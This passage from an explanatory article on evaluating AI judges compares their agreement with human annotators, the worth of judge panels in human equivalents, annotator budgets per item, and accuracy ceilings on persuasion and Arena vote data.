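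*Judge's Verdict* compares judges with three experts who checked 1,994 answers against reference answers. The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.801. The test calculates how far a judge's average kappa with the experts is from that figure, in standard deviations of the experts' kappas. Of 54 judges, 27 passed. The paper calls 23 of them "human-like" because their averages were within one standard deviation of the experts' average, and the other four "super-consistent" because theirs were more than one standard deviation above it.

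The paper leaves open whether the four super-consistent judges are more reliable than people or oversimplify difficult cases. The ceiling arithmetic supports the first explanation, since a judge that always gave the most popular label would agree with the experts more than they agree with one another. A "human-like" judge is therefore not necessarily better. The categories are also rather uncertain, because three experts form only three pairs, and a standard deviation based on three numbers can easily be far too small or too large.

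### What passing does not show

A judge can pass a comparison with people because the people agree so little with one another. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), human and AI raters classified research questions in astronomy, and the human raters agreed with one another at a kappa of only 0.17. Every AI model agreed with the expert only slightly more than that, and the paper concludes that no rater's labels were reliable. It recommends simplifying the categories and measuring human agreement again before testing any judge. Omar and colleagues similarly advise using their test only if human agreement is at least 0.2.

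High agreement among people isn't sufficient either, because all these tests count the annotators' shared mistakes as correct.

A judge can also pass the test while representing a minority badly. If 90% of annotators belong to one group, replacing a random label mostly tests whether the judge fits that group. Omar and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running the test separately for each group when the judge should represent all of them. This requires enough annotators from the smaller groups, and someone has to decide in advance which groups matter.

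A judge that passes these tests can still rank systems incorrectly, because the tests don't check whether its mistakes favor one system. Developers who want a leaderboard should also compare the judge's ranking with the human one.

These tests replace one annotator at a time. A developer who replaces all three annotators with the same judge no longer has three independent opinions, and using three different judges may not help much if they make the same mistakes.

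### How many people a panel of judges is worth

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured how much independent information a large panel of judges provides. They had 32 language models label items from three parts of ChaosNLI, which has enough human labels per item to give a good estimate of how people's labels are split. They then calculated how many randomly chosen people would estimate this split as accurately as the panel.

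Suppose people split 60 to 40 between two labels. If we estimate that split from one random person's label, our estimate is either 100 to 0 or 0 to 100, and its expected squared error, summed over both labels, is 0.48. With m people, the expected error is 0.48 / m. A panel of judges of any size that splits 90 to 10 has a squared error of 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.18. Its estimate is therefore about as accurate as one from 0.48 / 0.18, or about 2.7, people.

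The table gives the results for the 32 judges. The middle column is an estimate of what an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth. The last column measures how varied the judges' errors were, not how accurate their combined estimate was.

| Task | Worth of 32 judges, by accuracy of label shares | Worth of unlimited similar judges | Worth of 32 judges, by variety of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
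| MNLI | 2.3 people | 2.4 people | 4.2 people |
| SNLI | 3.8 people | 4.0 people | 6.5 people |
| αNLI | 3.4 people | 3.7 people | 6.5 people |

Adding more judges of the same kind would have helped very little, because averaging reduces the errors that differ between judges but not the errors they share. The panels were equivalent to about two independent votes on a third measure, based only on whether each judge chose the correct label.

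The two human equivalents differ because judges can make different errors that don't cancel out, which leaves a poor average. For a developer who wants to know how people divide, the accuracy of the label shares is more relevant, and by that measure four random people were at least as good as all 32 models.

This doesn't mean that four people would also be better at finding the correct answer. Choosing a panel's members well can still help. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two members. This increased the variety of errors by 25% to 56% and raised the panel's accuracy slightly, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The new members ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy, while the ones they replaced ranked in the top six. The best judges were often redundant because they made the same mistakes. However, the researchers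 selected the panels using the same labels they used to measure accuracy, so gains this small might not appear on new items.

### How many annotators each item needs

Developers with a limited budget for human labels must choose between labeling many items once and fewer items several times. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology looked for the best balance when comparing two AI models.

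One study fitted a statistical simulator to five sets of human labels, most of them about toxic, offensive or unsafe text. In the simulation, model A gives each label exactly as often as people do, and model B is a distorted version of A. The study tested how reliably different numbers of items and annotators would show that A was better, for budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels.

On every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough for at least one way of scoring the models, if the researchers divided the labels well between items and annotators. The successful design with the fewest labels almost always had more than ten annotators per item, while the usual practice is one to five. In a later summary, *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) explain that the best balance between items and annotators depends on the score. More items help most if the goal is to match majority labels,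 and more annotators help most if the goal is to reproduce the range of opinions.

The figure of more than ten annotators per item may be too high for an ordinary judge. In the simulation, adding annotators per item also added responses from each model, so part of the benefit could come from measuring the models better. A judge that gives one fixed verdict per item wouldn't get that benefit. The simulation also treats labels as independent, although in practice one person labels many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), a follow-up from the same two institutions, accounts for individual annotators and still recommends that dataset creators seriously consider using more of them per item.

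The right number depends on what the developer wants to learn:

| Question | Labels needed per item |
|---|---|
| How often does the judge agree with a random person? | 1 |
| How often do two people agree? | 2 |
| Where in its possible range is the ceiling for two-way choices? | At least 4, preferably many more |
| Does the judge reproduce the spread of opinion? | Often more than 10 |

For the first question, labeling a new item always gives more information than relabeling an old one, because agreement varies between items as well as between people. A developer could therefore collect one label for most items and ten or more for a small random sample, which would show how much the judge could still improve.

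### A persuasion study

In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) asked 288 participants which of two arguments for banning single-use plastics was more persuasive. Each participant judged 10 of 50 pairs, so each pair received about 58 votes. Two participants who judged the same pair agreed only 56% of the time, barely better than chance. The AI judge, GPT-5-mini, matched the majority on 72% of pairs.

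With 56% agreement between people, the best possible judge would agree with a random participant between 56% and 67% of the time. The 16-point gap between 72% and 56% therefore overstates any advantage the judge had over participants in predicting individual choices. A typical participant would also match the majority about 56% to 67% of the time, so the judge, at 72%, probably did somewhat better than a typical participant. But with only 50 pairs, the margin of error on the 72% is about 12 points either way.

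The judge could also be far below its limit. If every pair divided people 67 to 33, the majority of 58 voters would almost always pick the more popular argument, and a perfect judge could match nearly every majority label. If most pairs were close to 50–50, many of the majorities would be due to chance and the limit would be much lower. The 58 votes per pair should be enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

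Bamberger and colleagues also calculated the judge's advantage probability, which was 84%, but with a pool this large, another person with the same tendencies as the participants would already get about 78%. The participants' alpha was 0.118, below the minimum that Omar and colleagues recommend for their own test. Low agreement between individuals matters less here than it would with three annotators, because averaging 58 votes reveals even a weak shared preference. With r = 0.118, the reliability formula gives about 0.88 for the vote shares.

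### Are judges near the limit on Arena votes?

Judges typically match 60% to 68% of individual votes on Arena-type choices. Each battle has only one vote, so it is unknown whether this is close to the limit.

If 68% were the ceiling, two users would agree on between 56% and 68% of battles, which is plausible when the chatbots are strong and similar. But if Arena users agreed as often as the InstructGPT annotators did (72.6%), the ceiling would be between 73% and 84%, and a judge that agreed with users 68% of the time would have considerable room to improve. We can't determine the ceiling from older studies, because their annotators had different instructions and compared different systems.

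A judge can't exceed the ceiling except by luck, so the best results of existing judges give some indication of where it is. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, the best judge matched 74.2% of 1,997 Arena votes. Allowing for chance, the ceiling on that sample is probably at least 72%, so 68% isn't a general limit for Arena votes. On Arena-Expert, the best of 21 judges reached only 66.4%, but that sample had just 449 pairs and may contain harder choices. Its ceiling could be slightly or much higher than 66.4%.

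The people who vote on Arena wrote the requests themselves, so they may know things about their needs that no judge can learn from the text. Outsiders might therefore agree with the original user less often than with one another. To find out how much judges can improve, researchers could take a few hundred battles, ask at least ten other people to vote on each one, and have the original users vote again a few weeks later. The other people's votes would show how well a judge could do from the text alone, and the users' repeat votes would show how much more it could gain by knowing the user.
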